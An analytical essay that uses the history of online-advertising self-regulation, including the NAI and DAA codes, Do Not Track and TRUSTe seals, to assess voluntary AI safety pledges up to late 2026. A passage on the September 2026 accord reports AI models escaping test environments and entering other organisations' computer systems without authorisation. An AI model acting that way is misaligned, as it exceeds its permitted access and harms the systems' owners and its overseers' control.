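# What the Collapse of Online Tracking Self-Regulation Predicts for Voluntary AI Safety Commitments

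## Online tracking, advertising codes and AI safety commitments

Many websites earn their money from advertising, but an advertising network often chooses which advertisements appear on them. These networks are separate companies that deliver advertisements to many unrelated sites and collect data about the people who see them. US advertising networks have written their own privacy codes since 1999. From 2011 to 2019 they also negotiated with browser makers and privacy advocates over Do Not Track, a browser signal that people could use to refuse tracking on every site at once. The negotiation ended without a definition of the signal that the industry would accept.

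Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have been making voluntary safety promises since 2023. Six of them signed the latest, an accord with President Trump, in September 2026. It is too early to know how well these promises will hold up, so the advertising codes, which date back more than twenty-five years, are a useful comparison.

### How an advertising network follows a browser

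In third-party tracking, a company whose site a person did not choose to visit records that person's visits across unrelated websites. Its basic tool is the cookie, a small text file that a web server places on a visitor's computer. The browser sends the cookie back whenever it contacts that server again, and other servers generally cannot read it.

*Online Profiling* (2000), a report to Congress by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, gives a good step-by-step account of tracking, using an invented shopper, Joe Smith, and an invented advertising network, USAad. Joe opens the site of a sporting goods shop. The shop's server sends his browser the page's code, which contains an invisible link to USAad, and the browser follows the link automatically. From the browser's request, USAad learns which page Joe is reading, what browser and operating system he has, and the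 number in any USAad cookie already on his machine. USAad sends back an advertisement and, if Joe has no USAad cookie yet, a new one with a unique number, say 58213. When Joe moves on to the page for golf bags, USAad receives the address of that page as well.

Then he searches for Hawaii on a travel site unrelated to the shop. USAad fills that site's advertising space too, so the page contains the same kind of link and Joe's browser sends the same number. USAad now has golf bags and Hawaii on file under 58213. Neither the shop nor the travel site could have compiled that file, because each sees only its own visitors. A week later, on a news site, Joe gets an advertisement for golf holidays in Hawaii.

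Joe did not have to click on an advertisement for this to happen, and his browser, on its default settings, did not tell him about the cookie. The network's file on Joe often identifies him only by a number, but it can gain his name if he registers at a site that passes on his details, or if a page address sent to the network happens to contain them. In 2000, DoubleClick, then the biggest network, estimated that it delivered 1.5 billion advertisements a day, and it had roughly 100 million profiles.

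### Opt-out cookies and the Do Not Track header

The industry's own remedy was the opt-out cookie, a small browser file that signals an advertising company to stop targeting that browser. It uses the same cookie mechanism as the tracking. Joe goes to the website of the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI), a US online advertising association, and selects the networks he wants to refuse. The NAI explained in 2003 that its tool then replaced a network's unique cookie with a general opt-out cookie. When Joe next opens a page with a link to USAad, his browser sends the general cookie, and USAad should pick an advertisement without regard to his past. He still sees advertisements, as one tracking company warns visitors in *Web browser cookie-based opt-out*.

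Because the opt-out is stored in a cookie, it applies to only one browser on one device. The NAI's *Consumer Opt-out* page warned that deleting cookies could also remove the opt-out, so people who cleared their cookies for privacy could be targeted again. AdExchanger's *The State of Opt Outs* quotes the privacy researcher Jonathan Mayer, who called cookies "very fragile" and a poor basis for firm privacy choices. The advertising trade groups offered a browser extension to protect opt-out cookies from accidental deletion.

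The NAI's 2003 explanation of its opt-out cookie also allowed networks to leave other cookies in place, such as those for counting and delivering advertisements. Christopher Soghoian, a security researcher, objected that after an opt-out many firms stopped tailoring advertisements but kept tracking users.

Do Not Track grew out of that objection. In July 2009, Soghoian and his collaborator Sid Stamm built a prototype for the Firefox browser that didn't rely on cookies (Hoyt, 2020, *The sad, slow-motion death of Do Not Track*). Stamm wrote the first version in a few minutes. Every request a browser sends includes a few lines of text, called headers, with details such as the languages the browser accepts. The prototype added two lines, one to refuse targeted advertising and one to refuse tracking. The version that browsers later adopted had a single line, `DNT: 1`. With the setting on, Joe's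 browser sends that line to the shop, to USAad and to every other server it contacts. Joe doesn't need a list of companies, and clearing his cookies doesn't turn the setting off.

The line does nothing by itself, though. USAad may stop recording Joe, stop only the tailored advertisements, or ignore the line, and the page loads in every case. A University of Oxford researcher calls this reliance on the tracking industry the weakest point of the idea. It was also unclear what a willing company should do, such as whether a site could still count its readers or hire an outside firm to count them. Sending the signal also carried a small risk. Companies can recognise a browser without cookies by combining its settings into a "fingerprint", and a header that few people send makes their browsers easier to recognise. Apple's Safari and Mozilla's Firefox have since started blocking trackers in the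 browser itself, which requires no cooperation from the tracking companies.

### The codes and the signal, 1999 to 2019

Eight advertising networks, including DoubleClick, announced the NAI at a government workshop in November 1999, and the Federal Trade Commission endorsed its principles in July 2000 in the second part of *Online Profiling*. The Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), a wider body of advertising and marketing trade groups, followed in about 2010 with a programme built on an icon that links to a notice and an opt-out page. Firefox added the Do Not Track setting in January 2011, Internet Explorer and Safari followed within three months, and Chrome added it in November 2012. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes technical standards for the web, set up a group to standardise the signal. The group first met in September 2011 and closed on 17 January 2019, according to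 the W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group* page.

### The AI commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made promises to the Biden administration on safety, security and trust, including a promise to test their models before release (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*). Eight more companies signed up that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

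The Frontier AI Safety Commitments date from a May 2024 summit in Seoul. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counts twenty companies that have signed them. Signatories promise to assess and reduce the risks of their models and to publish a safety framework.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous capability at which the policy requires added safeguards. The usual example is a model that could give real help to someone making a biological weapon. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed.

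The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) lays out a way for companies to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. A company may decline to sign the code, but it still has to obey the act.

The signatories of the accord of 29 September 2026, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX. The text, quoted at length in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), commits each company to internal controls on its models, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, as Duball observed the next day in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding'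 safety commitments*. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

### Self-regulation, co-regulation and backstop law

Self-regulation means that an industry or company writes and applies its own rules without a legal duty to do so. The rules are often a voluntary code, a published set of promises that companies choose to join and may leave. The NAI principles of 2000 are a clear example, even though government staff read and discussed the drafts. The 2026 accord also counts, despite the president's signature, because no federal statute requires the companies to keep it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also said that the company leaders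 had drafted the list of principles, as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. The government's role has grown since then, because a White House task force now agrees deadlines with the signatories. That moves the accord some way towards co-regulation, in which government and private parties share the writing or enforcing of rules.

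The advertising industry came close to co-regulation in 2000. In the second part of *Online Profiling*, a majority of the Federal Trade Commission asked Congress for a law setting basic privacy standards for tracking. A government agency would write the detailed rules and could approve an industry code that met the standards as a "safe harbor", so that companies following the code would count as complying with the law. The commission thought the NAI principles had a good case for approval, but Congress never passed the law. The EU has a similar arrangement for AI, with a binding act and a code that companies may use to comply with it.

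The commission wanted the NAI to be supported by a backstop law, a statute that applies to companies that stay outside a voluntary code or break it. NAI members then accounted for over 90% of the network advertising industry by revenue and advertisements served, but the commission argued that only legislation could bind the rest. It also expected trouble from companies that entered the market later and from members that dropped out. Commissioner Orson Swindle dissented. He saw no market failure, complained that his colleagues could not say who the missing 10% were, and feared that a law would take away the industry's reason to regulate itself.

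Swindle's first point had some force in 2000, when the code was new and nearly all the major companies had joined, but it looks weaker in hindsight. The World Privacy Forum (2007), a privacy research group critical of the industry, found that the NAI left out most of the industry groups engaged in behavioural advertising. This does not show that coverage fell from 90%, because the forum counted groups and the commission counted revenue. But the two findings do suggest that the share of the industry outside the code would grow beyond a tenth.

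Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, a general law already in force, bans unfair and deceptive practices, which may include breaking a public promise to customers. A company that had made no promises could not be accused of breaking one, so the commission asked for further legislation.

Frontier AI got a partial legal backstop sooner than online advertising did. California's governor signed a law in September 2025, and New York's signed another that December, requiring developers of the most powerful models to write and publish a safety framework whether or not they made commitments in Seoul. The CSIS study calls these requirements light-touch and finds that the state bills that succeeded mirrored what the companies were already doing. The future of these laws is uncertain because the Trump administration wants a federal law that would override state rules on AI. The accord's text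 says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" at some later time, as quoted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

### What collapsed

"Collapse" describes Do Not Track accurately but fits the rest only loosely. The signal ended as a standard when the W3C group closed, and Hoyt writes that by 2020 the vast majority of websites ignored it. The NAI lost members in its first years but gained others later, and both it and the DAA still exist.

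The NAI, however, stopped offering its opt-out tools on 15 September 2025, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *NAI Optout Tool Sunset and CPPA GPC Receipt Confirmation* (2025). Opt-outs that people had already submitted remain in effect, and the DAA's tools still work. The NAI now sends people to Global Privacy Control, a newer browser signal that some US state laws require companies to honour. Loeb & Loeb's *The NAI Sunsets Its Legacy Opt-out Tools* suggests that the NAI probably dropped the tools because state laws now require opt-outs that go further than the industry's own, which may make the old tools redundant. The NAI, which runs the oldest of the codes, still exists after a quarter of a century, but the choice it offers the public now depends largely on a signal backed by law.

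A voluntary code can fail in one part while the others hold, so each part needs to be judged separately. Companies need a reason to write a code, usually the threat of a law. Enough of them have to join, and the terms have to cover what people are worried about. Codes also differ in whether outsiders help draft them, how easily members can leave or weaken their promises, who checks compliance, and what the penalties are for a breach. In 2007 the World Privacy Forum complained of an unreliable opt-out cookie, rules that ignored newer tracking methods, thin membership, and an enforcement programme that was neither open nor independent. Which of these parts failed in advertising, and do the AI commitments have the same parts?

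## How the threat of law starts a voluntary code

In the spring of 1999 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) invited the advertising networks to discuss self-regulation, and by November they had founded the NAI. The networks had a commercial reason to accept, because a law would probably cost them more than a code, and a code can make a law less likely.

### The bargain in numbers

Suppose a law would cost an industry an amount L in lost revenue and compliance work. If the industry does nothing, the chance that the law passes in the next few years is p. If it adopts a code, lawmakers worry less and the chance falls to q. The expected cost of the law drops from pL to qL, so the code saves the industry (p − q)L. If the code costs c to run, the industry gains from it when

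(p − q)L > c

As an invented example, let L be 100 and c be 5. In a year of scandals and hearings, p is 0.30 and a code would lower it to 0.15. The code saves 15 and costs 5, so the industry adopts it. A few years later, politicians have lost interest, and p is 0.06 without the code and 0.03 with it. The code now saves only 3, so the industry drops it. The code still halves the risk, but with these costs it is worth keeping only while p without the code is above 0.10.

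The saving depends on the gap between p and q, so a threat can also be too strong to produce a code. If a law is almost certain, with p at 0.90 and q at 0.88, the code saves only 2, less than the 5 it costs. Commissioner Swindle raised a similar concern in 2000, warning that asking for a law would discourage self-regulation. The safe harbor that his colleagues proposed partly answers it. Suppose the law would cost 100 to companies outside an approved code and 60 to companies inside it. Even if the code doesn't change the chance of the law, so that p and q are both 0.30, joining it cuts the expected cost of the law from 30 to 18. That saving of 12 is still more than the 5 the code costs.

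An industry can also choose how strict its code is. When p is 0.06, a weaker code that costs 2 and lowers the risk of a law to 0.035 saves 2.5, so it is worth adopting even though the full code is not. As the threat of a law fades, an industry may therefore weaken its code instead of abandoning it.

The idea comes from research on pollution. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled polluters who join a voluntary agreement because they face a threat of legislation, and they extended the analysis in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). In their model, a polluter who accepts the agreement avoids the law entirely, so q is zero. The polluter will accept any agreement that costs it less than pL, so a weak threat leads to little environmental protection.

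Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, suggest why a voluntary code can make a law less likely. Consumers who want a law have to organise and lobby for it, which is expensive, so they will do it only if the law would be a big improvement. If an industry restrains itself a little, the improvement is smaller and the campaign may never start. They tested this on releases of toxic chemicals, using growth in the membership of conservation groups as a sign that the threat of regulation was rising. Firms facing a bigger threat cut their releases. However, membership is an imperfect measure of that threat, because members are also customers, neighbours and employees, who can put pressure on a firm without a legislature's help.

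This simple model treats an industry as a single decision-maker. But a company that stays out of the code benefits from the lower risk of legislation without the burden of complying, so a code can collapse even when it is good for the industry as a whole.

### The first cycle, 1999 to 2003

The legal threat to the advertising networks was strongest in mid-2000. According to FTC testimony, a majority of the commissioners concluded on 22 May 2000 that self-regulation was not enough and that online privacy in general needed a law. FindLaw's *FTC Reverses Course, Recommends Comprehensive Privacy Legislation; Senate Committee Expresses Interest* reports that Senator Ernest Hollings then had a bill that drew largely on the commission's recommendations, and that a Senate committee heard from witnesses on both sides. Christine Varney, speaking for a business coalition, defended self-regulation. Jerry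 Berman of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, said that legislation was necessary.

In July the commission voted four to one to issue the report, which endorsed the NAI's principles and asked Congress for a law to back them up. The networks agreed to put their principles into effect immediately while Congress considered the request.

Congress passed no such law. In October 2001 the commission's new chairman, Timothy Muris, announced that it would focus on enforcing existing laws before seeking new ones. *The Network Advertising Initiative* (Dixon, 2007), a critical report from the World Privacy Forum, traced the NAI's membership through old copies of its web pages, because the NAI kept no public list of past members. The associates in the table are companies that joined without having to follow the principles, a category the NAI introduced in 2002.

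| Date | Full members | Associate members |
|---|---|---|
| November 1999 | 10 | none listed |
| November 2000 | 12 | none listed |
| November 2001 | 5 | none listed |
| November 2002 | 2 | 3 |
| November 2003 | 2 | 2 |
| November 2004 | 4 | 2 |
| November 2005 | 7 | 17 |
| November 2006 | 8 | 17 |
| May 2007 | 8 | none listed |
| August 2007 | 10 | none listed |

Dixon concludes that the NAI began to fail once the outside pressure fell away. The fall from twelve members to two looks like the invented example above, but it overstates how many networks chose to leave, because it also counts any that closed or merged. Online advertising crashed along with other internet businesses in 2001, and some of the twelve names stopped being separate companies. NetGravity was already a division of DoubleClick, and Real Media merged with 24/7 Media.

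The companies that survived are better evidence. 24/7 Media and L90, another network, were both full members of the NAI in November 2001. A year later both were associates, still on the NAI's list but free of its rules. They chose this arrangement, the thin code of the example, after the threat of law had faded. 24/7 Media was a full member again by November 2004.

The model explains the years from 2004 to 2006 less well, because full membership grew from two to eight although the commission was not asking for a privacy law. The most likely reason is the recovery of the advertising market. The large number of associates in those years may have been partly a response to a different threat, the anti-spyware bills that the House of Representatives passed in 2004 and 2005. The associates included adware companies such as Direct Revenue, 180Solutions and Claria, whose software displayed advertisements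 on people's computers. Being on the NAI's list was an easy way for them to look respectable, though there is no direct evidence that this is why they joined.

### The second cycle, 2007 to 2015

The commission returned to the subject with a workshop on 1 and 2 November 2007. After it scheduled the workshop, several companies joined the NAI or announced that they would. Dixon took this as a sign that the industry wanted to be seen supporting self-regulation "only when alternatives are under consideration." Full membership rose by only two between May and August, but the timing is hard to explain in any other way, and the larger moves that followed fit the same pattern.

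In February 2009 the commission's staff published principles for behavioural advertising, advertising based on a record of what a person has done online. Jon Leibowitz, who became chairman the following month, warned that this might be the industry's last clear chance to prove self-regulation worked. The main advertising trade groups published their own principles that July, and in 2010 these became the DAA's programme.

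In December 2010 the commission's staff called for a Do Not Track mechanism, and in 2011 members of Congress introduced several privacy bills, including one in each chamber to require Do Not Track by law. On 23 February 2012 the Obama White House published a "Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights" and asked Congress to enact it. The same day, the DAA promised that its members would start to respect privacy choices made in the browser, which the industry had resisted until then. In the terms of the model, the industry raised its offer when p was at its highest since 2000.

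None of the bills became law. The DAA left the W3C's negotiations over Do Not Track in September 2013, and when the White House published the text of a privacy bill in February 2015, Congress did not take it up. The order of events fits the model, but the fading threat of legislation does not fully explain the DAA's exit. In 2012 Microsoft had announced that Internet Explorer would send the Do Not Track signal by default, and advertisers objected that a default setting did not show what the user wanted. That dispute would have given them a reason to leave even if Congress had been working on a bill.

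The second cycle also ended differently from the first. The DAA did not shrink to two members when the federal bills failed, and its programme is still running. One reason may be that states can also pass privacy laws. California passed a law in 2013 requiring websites to disclose how they respond to Do Not Track, and a much broader privacy act in 2018. For an industry that sells nationwide, p has to include the chance of a law in any large state.

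### Promises and orders, 2023 to 2025

The first AI commitments came amid real interest in legislation. Two months before the companies went to the White House in July 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that the government should consider licensing the most powerful models. The Biden administration said it was preparing an executive order and would also pursue a law. The companies intended their commitments to last until regulations covering much the same issues came into force.

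The 2023 promises look more like a stopgap than a code that heads off a law. In October 2023 the president followed them with an order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Altman's request for licensing could have been insincere, or a way of burdening smaller rivals, but he asked for more law than anyone was then offering.

President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This provides a useful test because the federal threat dropped suddenly, for reasons unrelated to the companies' conduct. If fear of federal action had been sustaining the commitments, some signatories should have lost interest. But in the following month Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published safety frameworks, as they had promised to do under the Seoul commitments before a summit in Paris that February. The weaker threat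 may have made the frameworks less strict, but it did not stop four of the largest companies from publishing them.

AI companies still faced pressure from the EU's AI Act, which was already in force, and from state legislatures working on AI bills. Much of the federal debate since then has been about state regulation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a budget bill clause that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years. California and New York passed their frontier AI laws later that year. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

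Pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state ones, can give companies a selfish reason to ask for regulation. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that companies expect state laws to cost them 40 and a single federal law replacing them to cost 25. The federal law would save them 15. This may be part of why technology executives were calling for regulation in September 2026, as PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported, while Trump and Congress were in no hurry to act. A draft bill from that month would have given them something like this trade. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Senate negotiators wanted to place a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

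### The accord of September 2026

The accord followed a series of alarming failures of control at companies that were about to sign it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed tests in which their models also got out of the test environment.

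Congress was moving slowly on AI legislation. In the middle of September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). A day later, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that there was almost no chance of a law before the November elections. On the morning of 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that negotiations had stalled between Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Cruz said that the committee could not take up a bill until after the election.

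That day the company leaders went to the White House. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, and company president Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Trump published the agreement on his social network as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using his preferred name for AI.

The text has one page of commitments and one page of signatures. Of its four layers, as Mascellino describes them, the internal controls are the most specific. They should track what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways. The hacking clause is clearly a response to the summer's incidents. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to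 work out standards, and they accepted the commitments whether or not a law ever makes them mandatory.

Also on 29 September, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single objection can stop. Cruz objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). It would be wrong to say that the accord killed the bill, because unanimous consent rarely works for a disputed measure and Republican leaders had already made their view clear. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who was at the White House event, promised "steady hands" and no legislation (Roll Call, 2026, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them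 (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The next notable federal step, the December deadlines for hiring auditors and setting minimum standards, also came from the White House, not Congress.

### Why sign when no law is near?

The threat model would fail here if the companies cared only about the next few weeks, because p was already close to zero, but it does better over a longer period. Just after the signing, Gold (2026) reported in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were bracing for a Democratic-controlled Congress. Public campaigning was growing too. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that by mid-October a movement called Team Human had begun to demand an international agreement to slow AI down. Maxwell and colleagues measured this kind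 of organising through conservation groups, and it makes a future law more likely.

Signing the accord also required little change. Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies already had several of its practices in place. If c is 1 rather than 5, cutting the risk of a law by two percentage points is enough to justify signing. But almost any small benefit would explain a promise that requires so little, so signing is weak evidence for any particular motive.

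Whether the accord makes a law less likely also depends on how politicians use it, and two people close to it disagreed about that from the start. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei, who had signed, told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If Sacks's view prevails, the accord becomes a reason not to legislate and q falls, whereas Amodei's view would make it a first draft of a law.

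A less flattering explanation of agreements like this one is that the government needs them. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, studied schemes in which a government gives good publicity and modest help to firms that meet environmental goals. Lyon showed that these schemes, which other economists had treated as a cheap substitute for regulation, may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out something stronger. This fits September 2026 better than the threat-of-law explanation does. In 2000 the FTC praised the NAI and asked for a law in the same report, so the body that approved the code also made the threat. In 2026 the White House approved the code while opposing new rules, and the threat came from a minority party that could not pass a bill.

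The companies also had their own motives, including reputation, which mattered a good deal that week. A leaked prospectus for Anthropic's sale of shares warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Basu quotes Huang saying at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned." A company that sells software to banks and hospitals needs them to believe that its models will stay contained.

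Security is a stronger motive in AI than it was in advertising. Tracking harmed the people being profiled but rarely the ad networks that held the profiles. A model that breaks out of a test and into someone else's computers also harms its developer, through lawsuits, lost customers and time spent cleaning up. The 2023 commitments included protecting unreleased models from theft, which the companies would have wanted to do even if no government had asked.

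AI companies also face pressure from their own staff, which the advertising networks do not seem to have faced much. Several of OpenAI's safety researchers resigned in 2024, and some criticised the company publicly. On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. People inside these companies know about the dangers, can leave for a rival, and sometimes talk to reporters. But the Times report suggests that staff cannot always make executives act on their warnings.

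## Who joins a code and what membership gives them

A code that wards off a law protects even the companies that never sign it, so each company would like the others to sign.

### Ten firms and one code

In the example industry, a law would cost 100, while a code would cost 5 and cut the chance of the law from 30% to 15%. If the industry consists of ten equal firms, each would pay 10 under the law and 0.5 to follow the code. If each firm that joins lowers the chance of the law by 1.5 percentage points, joining saves it an expected 0.15 (1.5% of 10) and costs it 0.5. Joining leaves the firm 0.35 worse off whatever the other nine do, so it stays out.

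The other nine would have gained 1.35 between them from its membership without paying for it, which economists call free riding. If all ten firms reason this way, nobody joins, and each has an expected cost of 3 instead of the 2, including the cost of the code, that each would have had if all ten had joined.

A firm will join if membership brings it a private benefit worth more than 0.35, such as customers who prefer members. A large firm has another reason to join. A firm with 40% of the market would pay 40 under the law and 2 for the code, and its joining would lower the chance of the law by 6 points. That saves it an expected 2.4, so it joins even if nobody else does. With these numbers, joining alone breaks even at a market share of one third. DoubleClick, the biggest network, was a full member of the NAI in all ten of the lists that Dixon recovered, even when there was only one other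 member.

But lawmakers may not respond so smoothly. Suppose they back off only when nine of the ten firms have joined. A code with nine members is then stable, because a member that left would save 0.5 but lose 1.5 by pushing the chance of the law back up to 30%. The tenth firm benefits without joining. A code with no members is also stable, because one firm joining alone wouldn't change what lawmakers do. Such a code will tend to be either nearly full or nearly empty, and a few departures can empty a nearly full one.

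### How much of online advertising the codes covered

In 2000, NAI members accounted for over 90% of the industry by revenue. Dixon quotes Alan Chapell, an advertising industry expert, who told a conference in July 2007 that at least 50 companies were presenting themselves as behavioural targeters and that about 10 were full NAI members. He called this "kind of a flare that's sent up to the FTC". The NAI's share by revenue must have been higher than a fifth, because its members included large networks such as DoubleClick. Still, about 40 companies were selling targeted advertising outside the code, which is the problem the FTC had expected from new entrants.

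The NAI's associate members, who did not have to follow its rules, made its coverage look better than it was. The 2006 list described seven of them as "members in-good-standing", including the adware company Direct Revenue. In the ten-firm example, an associate gets any benefit of being listed and saves the 0.5. That is attractive to outsiders and to full members such as 24/7 Media and L90, which both became associates.

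Associate membership may have led to full membership for AlmondNet, which was an associate in 2005 and 2006 and a full member by August 2007. But ValueClick was an associate in every November list from 2002 to 2006 and never a full member in that time. The NAI dropped the associate category in 2007 without explaining why.

The DAA tried to widen coverage by working through six trade groups, which represented advertisers, agencies, direct marketers and online publishers as well as the NAI's networks. This is a sensible answer to free riding because companies already belong to trade groups for the lobbying and contacts, so a group can attach a code to membership even if the code alone wouldn't attract them. Marc Groman, then head of the NAI, said in AdExchanger's *Think Do Not Track Is Defined?* that the NAI had about 95 members, all intermediaries, while the DAA also included brands, data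 brokers, internet providers and social networks.

The DAA's icon could have given members a private benefit if the public had looked for it. But the digital-rights group EFF cited a 2011 survey in which fewer than 5% of people recognised the icon, and it often failed to appear. The EFF also found no provision for removing bad actors from the DAA, so membership guaranteed little.

Some companies did value NAI membership by then. Groman said that every member had needed to change something to join, and that at least two companies had shut down a line of business in the previous year because it was incompatible with the code. Groman had an interest in making the NAI look strict, but a company would give up a line of business only for a benefit that nonmembers could not get. The benefit probably came from advertisers and agencies that preferred to buy from members, since few consumers had heard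 of the NAI.

### Adverse selection and the TRUSTe seal

A valuable badge that is easy to get also attracts the companies that most need to look trustworthy, because a company with something to hide gains much more from it than an honest company with a good name. Economists call this adverse selection.

The best evidence comes from privacy seals, the logos that certification companies sold to websites. The leading seller was TRUSTe, which also handled complaints against NAI members and was an NAI associate in 2005. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared certified and uncertified sites among roughly half a million of the web's most popular. The measure of trustworthiness came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated systems tested websites. One system entered a unique email address in each site's sign-up form and counted the messages it received.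 Another downloaded every program a site offered, installed each on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

| Sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 94.6% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 97.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 99.0% |
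| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 97.5% |

Sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites hold it more often than untrustworthy ones do. About 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, against 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so the seal was weak evidence that a site was untrustworthy. The gap remained when Edelman controlled for sites' popularity and compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which can fail the tests in more ways.

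The problem also seems to have grown. None of the 28 sites that TRUSTe certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 on its list in January 2006. But Edelman had no record of how sites behaved in earlier years, so the comparison had to assume that their past behaviour was similar to their current behaviour.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims could be true without affecting the result, because screening out some bad applicants can still leave a pool that is worse than average. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe judged different things. A site could send people hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman answered that visitors treated the seal as a general sign of good conduct.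 The study is therefore strong evidence that the seal misled people, but it doesn't show that certified sites broke the rules they had signed up to.

The Better Business Bureau's BBBOnLine seal did not have this problem, although three bad sites are too few to prove that it was better than no seal. Applicants had to belong to a local bureau, which had its own requirements, whereas TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. But the stricter programme was slow and issued only 631 certificates before closing to new applicants, while TRUSTe's list was more than twice as long.

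Direct Revenue had a TRUSTe seal and appeared on the NAI's list in the same period. The FTC and New York's attorney general also sued it over software that installed itself without consent. One company is not enough to show that the NAI's associates were worse than the rest of the industry, and nobody seems to have run Edelman's test on them.

### Who has signed the AI pledges

The White House commitments of 2023 eventually had 16 signatories. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined the original seven, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) announced in July 2024 that Apple had signed too. The twenty Seoul signatories are more international and include Samsung, Naver and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. In November 2026 ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration organised by President Macron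 of France. The signatories promise outside testing and ways of shutting models down, but the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

| Company | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | EU code | Accord, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| OpenAI | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
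| Google | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Microsoft | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Amazon | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Meta | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Nvidia | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| xAI | no | yes | safety chapter only | yes | no |
| Mistral | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Zhipu AI | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | no | no | no | no | no |

Every leading American developer has signed at least three of the five pledges, if xAI's partial signature counts. This is far better coverage than the NAI had in 2007. One reason is that few companies can build a frontier model, so each would bear a larger share of a law's cost. Another is that the pledges require little. If the code in the ten-firm example costs 1 instead of 5, each firm pays 0.1 to save 0.15, and all ten join without any private benefit. A long list of signatories may therefore show only that a pledge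 requires little of them.

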